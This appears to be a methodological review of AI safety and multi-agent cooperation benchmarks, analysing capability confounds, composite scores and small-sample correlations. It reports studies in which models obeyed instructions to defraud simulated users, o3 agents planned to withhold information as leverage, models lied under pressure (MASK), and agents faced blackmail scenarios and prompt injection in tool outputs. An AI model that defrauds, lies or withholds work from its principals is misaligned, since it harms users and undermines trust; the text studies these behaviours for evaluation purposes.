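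The capability score in the table averages results in coding, reasoning, mathematics, following instructions, knowledge and agentic tasks. It is rescaled so that the weakest model gets 0.

| Model | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, no reasoning | 0.82 | 0.89 |
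| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no reasoning | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.37 | 0.98 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.16 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | 0.98 |

The rank correlation between the two columns, which the study does not report, is about −0.69. More capable models generally did more harm.

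The experiment also suggests that the weak models scored well because they were unable to do more harm. Llama-3.1-405B often chose to do nothing, but the other models almost always obeyed the instruction to commit fraud. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most cautious of them, refused only 0.3% of the time. Because attempt rates were so similar, differences in harm must come mostly from what happened after the attempts began. The smaller Llama and Qwen-2.5 models could start private conversations but almost never obtained money through them.

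Because the models were told to commit fraud, the table cannot show which ones would do so on their own initiative. It also doesn't show that general capability determines how much harm a model does when ordered to. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 are about equally capable, but Gemini defrauded 5% of users and DeepSeek-R1 defrauded 41%. The most capable model, o4-mini, did no more harm than Qwen3-8B.

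Qibing Ren and colleagues suggest that model family and safety training also matter. If so, the training must have worked in some way other than open refusal, perhaps by making the agents less persistent or less persuasive. Alternatively, fraud may take skills that the six areas of the capability score don't cover. The table cannot distinguish these explanations, because agents that put little effort into fraud and agents that are bad at it would both get low harm scores.

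Small differences between safety scores mean little, because a difference of 0.01 represents a single user. DeepSeek-V3 defrauded 11%, 12% or 15% of users in different parts of the study, under apparently similar conditions. Two of the safety scores also differ from the study's main results, in which Claude 4 Sonnet defrauded 17% of users instead of 11%, and Qwen-2.5-7B defrauded 2% instead of 1%. The correlation is still about −0.69 when calculated with the figures from the main results.

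The test conditions also affect the score. When conversations were limited to 5 rounds, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 10.8% of them, compared with 60.2% when the limit was 40. Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate rose from 10.2% to 76.5% over the same range. When the researchers stopped the fraudsters from conferring in secret, the share of users that DeepSeek-R1 defrauded fell from 41% to 17%. A group's low harm score may therefore be due to a limit that the experimenters set, and it may not last once the agents are in use.

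### Combining safety with usefulness

Kavathekar and colleagues call TAMAS's joint score for safety and usefulness the Effective Robustness Score (ERS). In their published results, it equals the harmonic mean of the team's safety score, S, and the percentage of harmless tasks it completes when nobody is attacking it, P:

ERS = 2SP / (S + P).

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A team that does nothing would get 0 even with a safety score of 100, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50.

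The table shows some of the results, rounded to whole numbers.

| Model | How the team works | Safety | Harmless tasks | ERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Agents take turns | 54 | 17 | 26 |
| Qwen3-8B | Agents take turns | 18 | 60 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | One agent directs | 27 | 28 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | One agent directs | 36 | 21 | 26 |
| GPT-4o | One agent directs | 37 | 79 | 50 |

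Teams with similar combined scores can differ greatly in safety and capability. Among the teams that take turns, Flash-Lite is three times as safe as Qwen3-8B by the benchmark's measure but completes fewer than a third as many harmless tasks. Someone who needs a team to handle medical records might reasonably choose differently from someone who needs one to draft news articles, but neither could use the ERS to decide.

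The score also doesn't distinguish refusing an attack from failing to carry it out. When its agents took turns, Flash-Lite refused more than half of the attacks in the user's own request, so at least part of its safety score reflects restraint. DeepSeek-R1-32B, in the team with a central director, refused no attacks of any kind. Its safety score of 27 must therefore come from attacks it went along with but failed to complete. Averaging that score with its results on harmless tasks doesn't remove the credit for those failures.

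The harmless tasks also do not show whether a team did badly because it lacked the skill or because it refused innocent requests out of excessive caution. A team could be good at the harmless tasks but bad at the particular steps that the attacks require. Its high ERS would then be partly due to a gap in its skills that a later model might fill.

Capability also confounds the ERS, but in the opposite direction from a simple harm score. In the teams with a central director, GPT-4o and Flash-Lite had almost the same safety score, but GPT-4o's ERS was nearly twice as high because it completed far more harmless tasks. A developer could therefore raise a team's ERS considerably by making the team better at harmless tasks, without improving its resistance to attacks.

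## Whether a low cooperation score shows unwillingness or incompetence

A lack of ability makes agents look safe on a benchmark that counts harm and unhelpful on one that counts cooperation. An agent that never sends a colleague a document may be unwilling to share it, or may have lost track of the request.

Yadav and colleagues designed their joint-output test to distinguish unwillingness from incompetence. They concluded that some models could do the work but withheld information, while others shared information but failed to request what they needed or to submit finished work. Their evidence is good for some of the eight models and doubtful for others.

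### Sharing that costs nothing

The agents work for an imaginary company. Each of the 100 pieces of information is something like a department's budget or a quarter's sales figures, and a public directory lists who holds each one. In every round the agents take turns in random order, and each can send any number of messages. An agent that shares a piece of information keeps its own copy.

Every completed task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it. If r is this payment and n_i is the number of tasks that agent i submits, the agent's own revenue and the group's revenue are

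R_i = r n_i and W = R_1 + R_2 + … + R_10.

Sharing an item can raise W, but it doesn't directly change the sender's R_i. Every agent's prompt includes instructions to maximise the system's overall revenue and cooperate with the others, so an agent that follows them will share. This setup avoids a problem with the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a low cooperation score may only show that a model has understood the payoffs. Selfishness could still matter indirectly, because an agent might hold an item back to get something in return.

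The scripted ceiling follows from the order of play. In one round, a scripted agent requests every item it is missing, and the agents holding those items send them on their turns. By the next round, it can submit the task and receive a new one. Over 20 rounds, ten agents that each finish two tasks every two rounds complete 10 × 2 × 20/2 = 200 tasks. The script averaged 204 because copies of the items spread, so agents have fewer items to request.

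Yadav and colleagues also recorded the response rate, the percentage of requests that get a truthful reply, and submission efficiency, the share of ready tasks that agents submit. The response rate can exceed 100% because it also counts items that nobody asked for. GPT-5-mini answered only 45% of requests but submitted 95% of its ready tasks, which looks like reluctance to share. But an agent may overlook a request, so Yadav and colleagues ran an experiment in which the system took over part of the work.

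### Automating half of the exchange

In one condition, the system requests every missing item from all its listed holders in each round, and the agents decide whether to send what it asks for. Yadav and colleagues treat any shortfall here as a failure to cooperate. In the other condition, the system truthfully answers every agent's request. The agents still have to ask for the right items and submit their finished tasks, so a shortfall indicates a lack of competence.

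The table gives each group's output as a percentage of the script's.

| Model | Agents do everything | System makes the requests | System does the sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
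| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash score within ten points of each other when the agents do everything themselves. When the system makes the requests, Flash rises to 86.4% and GPT-5-mini falls to 18.6%. When the system does the sharing, GPT-5-mini reaches 95.3% and Flash gets 25.6%. These results suggest that Flash shares readily but is bad at asking or submitting, while GPT-5-mini can ask and submit but doesn't share enough.

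The two lowest scorers differ as well. o3 came close to the ceiling once the system did the sharing, so it must be able to ask and submit, while GPT-4.1-mini did badly in both conditions. Someone who saw only their scores, 16.9% and 5.8%, might conclude that both groups needed a more capable model.

Moderate reluctance to share can greatly reduce performance here, because each task needs four items. If an agent lacks all four and each request has a 60% chance of an answer, all four items arrive on the first try only 13% of the time (0.6⁴). With a 95% chance, they do so 81% of the time. An agent can ask again, but each delay uses one of the twenty rounds.

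### The agents' stated reasons

On every turn, each agent had to write "private thoughts" explaining its strategy. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these for set phrases. They classed a thought as hard defection if it mentioned withholding information, using it as leverage, or putting the agent's own tasks first. They classed 39.3% of o3's thoughts this way, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's and 2.7% of DeepSeek-R1's. For the other five models, the figure was 0.3% or less.

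The difference between o3 and the rest is too large to dismiss. Agents running on o3 planned to wait for replies before sending anything, while those running on Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about answering requests first to build goodwill. Yadav and colleagues conclude that the models they class as unwilling deliberately withheld information.

However, the prompt requires agents to include these thoughts in their answers, and Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the thoughts may rationalise choices instead of producing them. The agents also see their earlier thoughts in later rounds, so one mention of leverage could lead to many more. The prompt also includes a board showing how many dollars each agent has earned, which could encourage haggling, although Yadav and colleagues say that the environment has no financial framing.

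Some of the haggling may come from a misunderstanding. One o3 agent noted that an item had a value of 100 and would be "a great bargaining chip". These values are used only to check whether a sender has altered an item and don't affect what a task pays, so the agent may have mistaken the number for a price.

### Instructions, bonuses and less information

If unwillingness and incompetence are separate problems, they should respond to different remedies. Yadav and colleagues tried three. The first was an explicit policy telling agents to request what they need, send what others request, and submit tasks as soon as they can. The second was a bonus of $1,000 for each item shared. The third hid the board of earnings, the public system messages and the agent's record of its own thoughts.

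The table gives the average number of tasks completed.

| Model | No remedy | Explicit policy | Bonus for sharing | Less information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | 164.8 | 162.8 | 161.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 139.8 | 125.8 | 112.2 |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 128.8 | 123.0 | 133.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 166.4 | 137.3 | 118.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 156.8 | 137.3 | 117.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 | 75.0 | 68.2 | 64.4 |
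| o3 | 34.4 | 62.8 | 100.0 | 42.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 19.4 | 14.2 | 25.2 |

Yadav and colleagues summarise the results by saying that clear instructions help models that struggle to act, while a small reward helps models that hold back. o3 fits the second group, since the reward nearly tripled its output and helped it much more than the instructions did.

GPT-5-mini is classed as unwilling in the automation experiment, but it gained more from the policy than from the bonus, and the discussion of the remedies lists it among the models limited by competence. Unwillingness and incompetence can't both be its main problem. Its gain from the policy doesn't show which one is, because the policy tells agents to share as well as how to ask and submit. An agent that did better under the policy may have learned what to do, or may have become more willing to share because it was told to.

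The two models that did worst when the system handled sharing should have gained most from clear instructions. Flash gained only 21%. GPT-4.1-mini gained 64%, but that is only about eight extra tasks out of a possible 204. Hiding information helped it more, which Yadav and colleagues attribute to less competition between the agents. A weak model might also do better because it has less to read.

Even o3's response to the bonus is hard to interpret. Its response rate rose only from 60% to 69%, while its submission efficiency rose from 45% to 77%. Dividing completed tasks by submission efficiency gives a rough count of the tasks that were ready, which rose from 77 to 129. Roughly half of the improvement therefore came from submitting ready tasks, which the bonus did not reward. Agents that stopped haggling may have focused more on their own work, but then the bonus changed more than their willingness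 to share.

### Why o3-mini did worse with help

The automation experiment has a more serious problem. Requests are free and the system asks every holder, so agents that otherwise behave as before should complete at least as many tasks when the system makes their requests. Yet o3-mini's output fell by two thirds, from about 103 tasks to 35, and GPT-5-mini's fell by half.

Withholding doesn't fully explain o3-mini's fall, because its submission efficiency also dropped, from 95.4% to 60.7%. An agent that holds all four items gains nothing by not submitting the task. Roughly 58 tasks were ready, and submitting them all would have raised o3-mini from 17% to about 28% of the ceiling, still well below the 50% it reached without help. Its response rate also fell, from 94.6% to 76.5%.

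One possible explanation is overload. If the items start out evenly divided, each agent lacks about seven of the eight items its two tasks require, so the system sends about 70 requests in the first round. It may send more later, because it asks every holder of an item. Multiplying messages per task by the number of tasks suggests that messages rose from about 450 to 820 over an o3-mini run. Unlike a script, a language model may forget to submit its own tasks when it has many requests to answer.

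The private thoughts are also evidence against deliberate withholding. Only 0.1% of o3-mini's thoughts contained hard-defection language. The runs those thoughts came from averaged just 27 tasks, compared with 103 in the main results, so even groups that did very badly hardly ever wrote about withholding.

When the system made the requests, GPT-5-mini's agents answered 65% of them instead of 45%, but completed half as many tasks and submitted fewer of their ready tasks. Unlike o3-mini, GPT-5-mini wrote about trading. An agent that trades may answer colleagues who offer something in return but ignore automatic requests, which come without an offer. That would be a real failure to cooperate, although the experiment may have exaggerated it by removing the offers.

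The sharing test therefore also measures competence. GPT-4.1-mini is the clearest example, since it answered 87% of the automatic requests but reached only 30% of the ceiling. It submitted only 55% of its ready tasks, which means that much of its shortfall had nothing to do with refusing to share.

An additional condition could separate these effects. The system would make the requests and submit the finished tasks, so that the agents only had to share, and the experimenters would vary how many requests each agent received. A model that shared everything when it got three requests but not when it got thirty would be overloaded, while one that withheld items in both cases would more likely be unwilling.

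### Uncertain response rates and unstable behaviour

Response rate is the obvious alternative to total output, but a low rate may be partly the fault of the agents making the requests. Flash answered 66% of its fellow agents' requests and 94% of the system's, perhaps because the agents' requests were unclear.

The published response rates also differ between tables. The rate for o3-mini is 94.6% in the main results but 70.5% in the appendix's comparison of runs of different lengths. For GPT-4.1-mini, it falls from 77.0% to 15.8%, although the average output is identical in both tables. The tables may define the response rate differently, so small differences in the rate are a poor basis for judging motives.

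The same comparison suggests that GPT-5-mini's unwillingness isn't a stable trait. In ten-round runs, its agents completed 66 tasks and answered every request, so the model is willing to share in at least some circumstances. In twenty-round runs, they answered 55% of requests and completed 75 tasks, only nine more in twice as many rounds. Results varied widely across the longer runs, so cooperation may have broken down in some groups but not others.

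Yadav and colleagues also doubled the number of agents and reported that submission efficiency fell sharply, for example from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison appears to be a mistake, which weakens it as further evidence of overload. For all eight models, the figure for twenty agents equals the number of completed tasks divided by 400, the approximate maximum for a group of that size, so it measures output rather than how many ready tasks the agents submitted. Measured by output at both group sizes, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell only from 80.5% to 73.2%, though DeepSeek-R1 did get much worse, falling from 42.2% to 20.4%.

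Unwillingness can still be distinguished from incompetence in the clearest cases. Flash shares when the system asks it to, and its output is low because it is bad at asking and submitting. o3 seems unwilling, since it can ask and submit, its agents wrote about withholding items, and paying them to share helped a great deal. The evidence of unwillingness is weak for o3-mini.

### Checking what the agent understands

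Experimenters can also test whether an agent understands a task, instead of automating part of it. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) introduced comprehension questions for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The questions covered the rules (such as the highest possible payoff), the history (such as what a player did in round five) and the current state (such as a player's total points). Llama-2, Llama-3 and GPT-3.5, which are now very old models, mostly answered between 80% and 100% of the questions correctly.

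The questions also helped the researchers improve the prompt. In an earlier version, Llama-2 had to add up the players' points and often got the totals wrong, so the final version supplied them. Without this change, the researchers might have mistaken arithmetic errors for evidence of the model's disposition.

Comprehension checks show whether a model misunderstood the prompt, but not whether it can work out a good strategy. Someone who knows how every chess piece moves may still play badly. A model that answers every question correctly and then cooperates may be generous, or may have failed to work out that defecting would earn more.

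Fontana and colleagues addressed another source of ambiguity by using scripted partners. When copies of a model play one another, each copy's behaviour depends on the others', and one mistake can set off a long series of retaliations. The scripted partners cooperated at random with a fixed probability, whatever the model did, so the researchers could see how each model responded to a known level of hostility over 100 rounds. Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 often forgave partners that defected less than 30% of the time, while Llama-3 mostly defected unless its partner always cooperated.

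With the payoffs used earlier, a partner that cooperates with probability α gives a cooperator 3α points on average and a defector 5α + (1 − α) = 1 + 4α. Defecting therefore earns 1 + α more, and it can't provoke retaliation because the partner ignores the model's moves. But the model has to infer from the history that its partner is unresponsive. If it keeps cooperating, it may be forgiving, or it may have failed to make that inference.

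Fontana and colleagues assumed an answer to this question when they chose how many past rounds to show the model. They looked for the number that made it defect reliably against a partner that always defects, reasoning that defection is the only logical response once the pattern is clear. That is true for a player whose goal is to score points, as the prompt instructs, but a model disposed to cooperate unconditionally would look as if it had a bad memory.

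### Comparing a group with one well-informed agent

A different control measures how much a group loses through its members' interaction. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) adapts the hidden profile, an experiment from social psychology in which a group has to choose between several options. All members have some facts in common, but each also has facts that nobody else knows, and the group needs these to find the right answer. For comparison, a single agent gets all the facts.

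*Consilience* (2026) summarises results from HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks that a single agent can solve when given all the facts. A group that fails must therefore have gone wrong in exchanging or combining information. The researchers also check that agents rarely choose correctly before the discussion, so a group is unlikely to succeed by luck. Across 15 models, groups often reached the wrong answer even though their members had enough information between them, and neither model size nor reasoning ability reliably predicted success.

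This design rules out the explanation that the problem was too hard for any one agent, but it doesn't show why an agent didn't share a fact. The agents don't know whether the others have the same information, so one may leave out a crucial fact because it assumes that everyone already knows it. Groups of people make this mistake too, and spend much more time on facts they all share than on facts that only one of them has.

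*CooperBench* (2026) examines why teams of coding agents fail. Its researchers read some of the failed runs, defined categories of failure, and had GPT-5 sort the remaining runs. The paper attributes the failures to gaps in three capabilities: exchanging important information, keeping commitments, and anticipating what a partner will do.

Reading transcripts can reveal problems that experimenters wouldn't have thought to test for, but it can't establish whether an agent could have acted differently. An agent that promises to leave a file alone and then edits it may have forgotten its promise or decided to break it. Calling this a capability gap assumes that the agent forgot. To find out, an experimenter would have to change the agent's conditions, for example by reminding it of the promise just before it acts.

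### Predicting full effort

Another approach is to measure an agent's skills one at a time, predict what it could achieve by using them all, and compare the prediction with what it does. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, did this for single models. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each measurement of a block is imprecise, but the model can improve its estimates by measuring as often as it likes.

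The researchers first asked each model just to estimate the height of a block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the tower task thousands of times. In each simulation, they added errors of that size to the true heights and picked the two blocks that appeared tallest. The average height of these towers is what the model should achieve if it measures as carefully as it did when measuring was its only job. Goal-directedness is then

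(actual result − random result) / (predicted result − random result).

Suppose a tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm and the simulation predicts 17 cm. A model that averages 16 cm has a goal-directedness of 0.5. A model that is bad at measuring has a lower predicted result, so it can still score 1 by fully using the ability it has.

Most of the models that Everitt and colleagues tested scored below 1 on some tasks, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step. Prompts that urged them to try harder helped only somewhat. The researchers also report that this shortfall is distinct from the general decline in performance on longer inputs.

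This method separates the use of an ability from the ability itself, as long as the separate tests cover every skill the task needs. Combining skills may itself be a skill, in which case a model that can measure and build separately but has trouble doing both together would look unmotivated. Piatti and colleagues tested separate skills for GovSim and used the results to explain survival across models, but didn't use them to predict how long each group could have lasted with full effort.

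For the joint-output test, an experimenter could measure how reliably one agent answers seven requests at once when it has nothing else to do, and how reliably it submits a ready task. Simulating a group with those abilities would give a ceiling on how many tasks that model could complete. o3-mini's 35 tasks would be close to a ceiling of 40 but far below one of 200.

### Establishing what the model knows first

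Research on honesty faces the same problem, because a false statement may be a lie or a mistake. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) separate the two by finding out what a model believes before judging what it says. They ask it about a fact three times in neutral terms, with two more indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. Separately, they give it a reason to lie, for example by asking it to write a press statement for an organisation that would prefer a different answer. They count the statement as a lie if it contradicts the model's consistent belief, whether or not that belief is true.

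On this measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least of ten leading models, in 27% of cases, while Grok 2 lied in 63%. Across 27 models, the amount of computation used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the accuracy of the models' beliefs and −0.60 with their honesty. A test that counted only true and false statements would have mixed these opposite trends.

MASK separates lying from ignorance in each case, but its main score, one minus the share of cases in which the model lies, still partly depends on capability. This is because a case doesn't count as a lie if the model has no consistent belief. Suppose one model has a belief in 50% of cases and lies in 60% of those. It lies in 30% of all cases and scores 70%. Another has a belief in 90% of cases and lies in 40% of those, so it lies in 36% of all cases and scores 64%. The second model lies less often when it has a belief but gets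 the lower score. Dividing the number of lies by the number of cases in which the model has a belief would correct this, though the two models might then be judged on different questions.

The same method could help with groups of agents. After each turn in the joint-output test, the experimenter could pause the run and ask a copy of the agent, in neutral terms, which requests are still waiting and whether it holds the items. The copy's answers would not go back into the run, so they wouldn't remind the original agent of the requests. If o3-mini's copies couldn't list the waiting requests, its agents probably lost track of them. If the copies listed them correctly and the agents still sent nothing round after round, unwillingness would be a much better explanation.

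## What a correlation across models can and cannot show

Yadav and colleagues concluded from only eight models that capability does not predict cooperation. They report a rank correlation of 0.08 between capability and joint output, and a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the data follow a straight line, of 0.16. Both are close to zero, but a study of eight models could easily produce such values even if capability mattered a good deal.

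### How much eight models can show

Fisher's transformation turns a correlation r into a quantity whose sampling error is easy to calculate:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)).

A correlation of 0.16 gives z = 0.161. If the n models are independent, the standard error of z is about 1/√(n − 3), which here is 1/√5 = 0.447. The 95% interval for z is 0.161 ± 1.96 × 0.447, or −0.715 to 1.038. Reversing the transformation gives an interval for the correlation of about −0.61 to +0.78.

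Results from the eight models can't rule out a correlation of either +0.78 or −0.61 between capability and joint output. A correlation of +0.78 would mean that joint output follows capability about as closely as the conversation benchmark MT-Bench did in *Safetywashing*, while −0.61 would mean that more capable models usually cooperate less.

The same transformation shows how many models a study needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need

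n = ((1.96 + 0.84)/z)² + 3,

where z is the transformed true correlation. For a true correlation of 0.4, the level below which Ren and colleagues call a correlation low, z is 0.424 and n is about 47. The table gives other values. They are slightly optimistic for rank correlations, which need a few more models.

| True correlation | Models needed for an 80% chance of detection | Chance of detection with eight models |
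|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 194 | 7% |
| 0.4 | 47 | 16% |
| 0.6 | 20 | 34% |
| 0.8 | 10 | 69% |

A study of eight models would miss a true correlation of 0.4 about five times in six, so finding no correlation is weak evidence against a capability confound.

Even a true correlation of zero wouldn't show that capability has no effect on a safety score, because capability might raise one part of the score and lower another. In the automation experiment, output when the system did the sharing had a rank correlation of −0.48 with output when it made the requests, calculated from the published percentages for the eight models. That figure is as imprecise as the others. But if capability helps agents to ask and submit while making them less willing to share, the two effects could cancel out in the total.

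### Correlations that changed as the panel grew

Wang and colleagues found that several correlations changed as they added models. Their preprint reports an audit of four single-agent safety benchmarks, with up to 22 models from nine developers. In one of the benchmarks, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are safe or unsafe.

With eighteen models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of only +0.02 between safety on AgentHarm, the test of harmful tasks, and the share of safe records that a model recognised as safe. With seven models, the correlation had been −0.64, which looked like a plausible trade-off, since a cautious model might refuse harmful tasks but also raise false alarms. When they drew random sets of seven from the eighteen, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

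Fisher's formula gives an interval of −0.94 to +0.22 for the correlation of −0.64 across seven models. That interval includes zero, which would have been some warning that the correlation might not hold. There would have been no such warning in another case. Across the first nine models, the share of safe records that a model recognised had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU, the exam-question benchmark, and the interval was about 0.43 to 0.97. With twenty models, the correlation fell to 0.16.

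The formula accounts for the chance variation that arises when researchers pick models at random from a large population. In practice, they test the models they can access and afford to run, and the first nine may have been an unusual set. Adding more models of the same kind would narrow the interval without making the set more typical.

The result also depended on how Wang and colleagues scored the answers. The share of safe records a model recognises does not measure how many unsafe ones it identifies. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU for the same twenty models. R-Judge's official metric is F1, the harmonic mean of recall (the share of unsafe records that the model identifies) and precision (the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct). F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU.

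F1 can reward a model for making no judgment at all. Since 52.7% of R-Judge's records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 is

2 × 0.527/(1 + 0.527) = 0.69.

Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower than this, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The answer to whether R-Judge mainly measures capability therefore depends largely on the choice of metric.

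Capability can also affect a safety score through unreadable answers. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys an attacker's instructions hidden in a tool's output. The share of answers that the scoring program could read ranged from 39% to 100% across models, and more capable models tended to have higher shares. Llama-3.1-8B gave only 116 readable answers out of 300 and resisted the attack in 31.9% of those. Its score would rise to 73.7% if every unreadable answer counted as safe, and fall to 12.3% if every unreadable answer counted as a successful attack. All of o3-mini's answers were readable, so its score is 87.3% however unreadable answers are counted.

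### Different outcomes and different developers

Wang and colleagues found that more capable models tended to do better at simulated customer-service tasks but worse on misalignment safety, meaning how often a model avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. They measured capability by averaging standardised results on MMLU and GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. This measure had a correlation of +0.60 with task success and −0.44 with misalignment safety.

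The second result weakened when Wang and colleagues added newer models. The correlation between capability and misalignment safety was −0.16 across all 40 models and +0.07 among the 19 added models. Capability may have a different relationship with safety in the newer models, but the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.25 to +0.78, so the change could also be due to chance. The researchers did not repeat the customer-service test on the larger set of models.

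Comparing models from the same developer removes some of the differences in how companies train their models. The table gives the rank correlation between capability and two safety scores for each developer with at least four models.

| Developer | Models | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 | +0.64 |
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 | +0.67 |
| Qwen | 5 | −0.90 | +0.80 |
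| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| Weighted average | | −0.14 | +0.26 |

The averages are near zero because positive correlations for some developers offset negative ones for others. Each figure is also very uncertain. Mistral's −1.00 is weaker evidence than it looks, because four models in random order would have a perfect correlation, positive or negative, one time in twelve.

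A correlation across all models can have the opposite sign from the correlation within every developer. Suppose developer X has three models with capability scores of 1, 2 and 3 and safety scores of 5, 4 and 3. Developer Y's models have capability scores of 4, 5 and 6 and safety scores of 8, 7 and 6. Within each developer, safety falls as capability rises, and the correlation is −1. Across all six models it is +0.54, because Y's models are both more capable and safer than X's. If X's trend continues, a more capable next model will be less safe, although the +0.54 might lead a customer to expect a safer one.

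Safety scores in the real panel also differ widely between companies. o3-mini, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 did about equally well on the two knowledge tests, but their misalignment safety scores were 0.99, 0.70 and 0.19. Safety training may explain the gap, or the models may differ in skills that the knowledge tests don't measure.

### Runs, copies and related models

Multi-agent experiments produce a lot of data about very few models. Yadav and colleagues ran each of their eight models five times in groups of ten copies, for a total of 40 runs and 400 agents. If an analyst used n = 400 in Fisher's formula, the interval for a correlation of 0.16 would be 0.06 to 0.25, and the link between capability and cooperation would appear well established.

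The 400 agents have only eight capability scores between them. Repeated runs show how much one model's results vary and make its average more precise. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average of 161 tasks, for example, has a margin of error of only 2.9. But repeated runs add little information about how capability relates to results across models, just as measuring the same eight people fifty times each would add little about how height relates to weight in general.

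The eight models provide fewer than eight independent pieces of evidence, because models from one developer often share training data and methods. Four are from OpenAI, two are from Google, and one each is from Anthropic and DeepSeek.

One way to allow for this is a cluster bootstrap. The analyst draws whole developers at random, with replacement, and keeps all the models of each developer drawn, so a developer may appear more than once or not at all. The analyst repeats the draw many times, calculates the correlation for each resulting set of models, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

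After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between safety on AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks across 19 models. Treating the models as independent would give an interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.9, while resampling the eight developers gave a wider one, 0.17 to 0.97. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) similarly resampled by model family, using 53 models from 31 families.

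### Choosing a measure of capability

A correlation with capability also depends on how capability is measured. Yadav and colleagues used Chatbot Arena ratings, which are an awkward choice because Ren and colleagues had classed Chatbot Arena as an alignment benchmark, with a 62.1% correlation with capability. People choosing between two answers may reward tone and length as well as skill.

An imperfect measure usually weakens the observed correlation. Suppose capability has a true correlation of 0.4 with cooperation and 0.62 with arena ratings, and whatever else affects the ratings is unrelated to cooperation. The expected correlation between ratings and cooperation is then 0.4 × 0.62, or about 0.25. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 125 models, compared with 47 for a correlation of 0.4.

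The correlation could also overstate the effect of capability. If voters prefer agreeable models, and agreeable models share information more readily, ratings and cooperation would rise together even if capability had no effect.

The static knowledge tests that Wang and colleagues used have a different weakness. A model can answer exam questions without using tools or planning ahead, so two models with the same knowledge can differ in how well they act. Wang and colleagues tried adding a test of how models call software functions, but it mostly measured whether they followed strict syntax. The correlation also depends on which knowledge test is used, since R-Judge's balanced accuracy has a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU and 0.49 with GPQA.

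A researcher could look for a capability test closer to the multi-agent task, but the test can be too close. For example, if the researcher adjusted GovSim's survival times for how much each model says it would catch, this would remove part of the behaviour the researcher wants to study.

Old tests also stop separating strong models. If a model is right 90% of the time, its score on a 500-question test has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/500), or about 1.3 percentage points. If every leading model scores between 90% and 92%, much of their order is due to chance. A correlation based on that order will tend towards zero, whatever the true relationship.

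Safety tests can saturate too. Wang and colleagues first ran their jailbreak test with a single jailbreak, and 11 of 22 models tied for first place by refusing every request. Averaging over three jailbreaks broke the tie, and the adjusted correlation with AgentHarm rose from 0.50 to 0.72.

### The capability of a mixed group

Ten copies of one model share one capability score, but a group of different models has several scores, which can be combined in more than one way. The table shows three invented groups.

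| Group | Members' capability | Mean | Weakest | Strongest | Cooperation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70, 70, 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 0.8 |
| B | 95, 60, 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 0.3 |
| C | 85, 85, 55 | 75 | 55 | 85 | 0.6 |

For the same groups behaving the same way, the rank correlation between capability and cooperation depends on how a group's capability is defined. It is +0.5 if capability is the mean of the members' scores, +1 if it is the weakest member's score, and −1 if it is the strongest member's.

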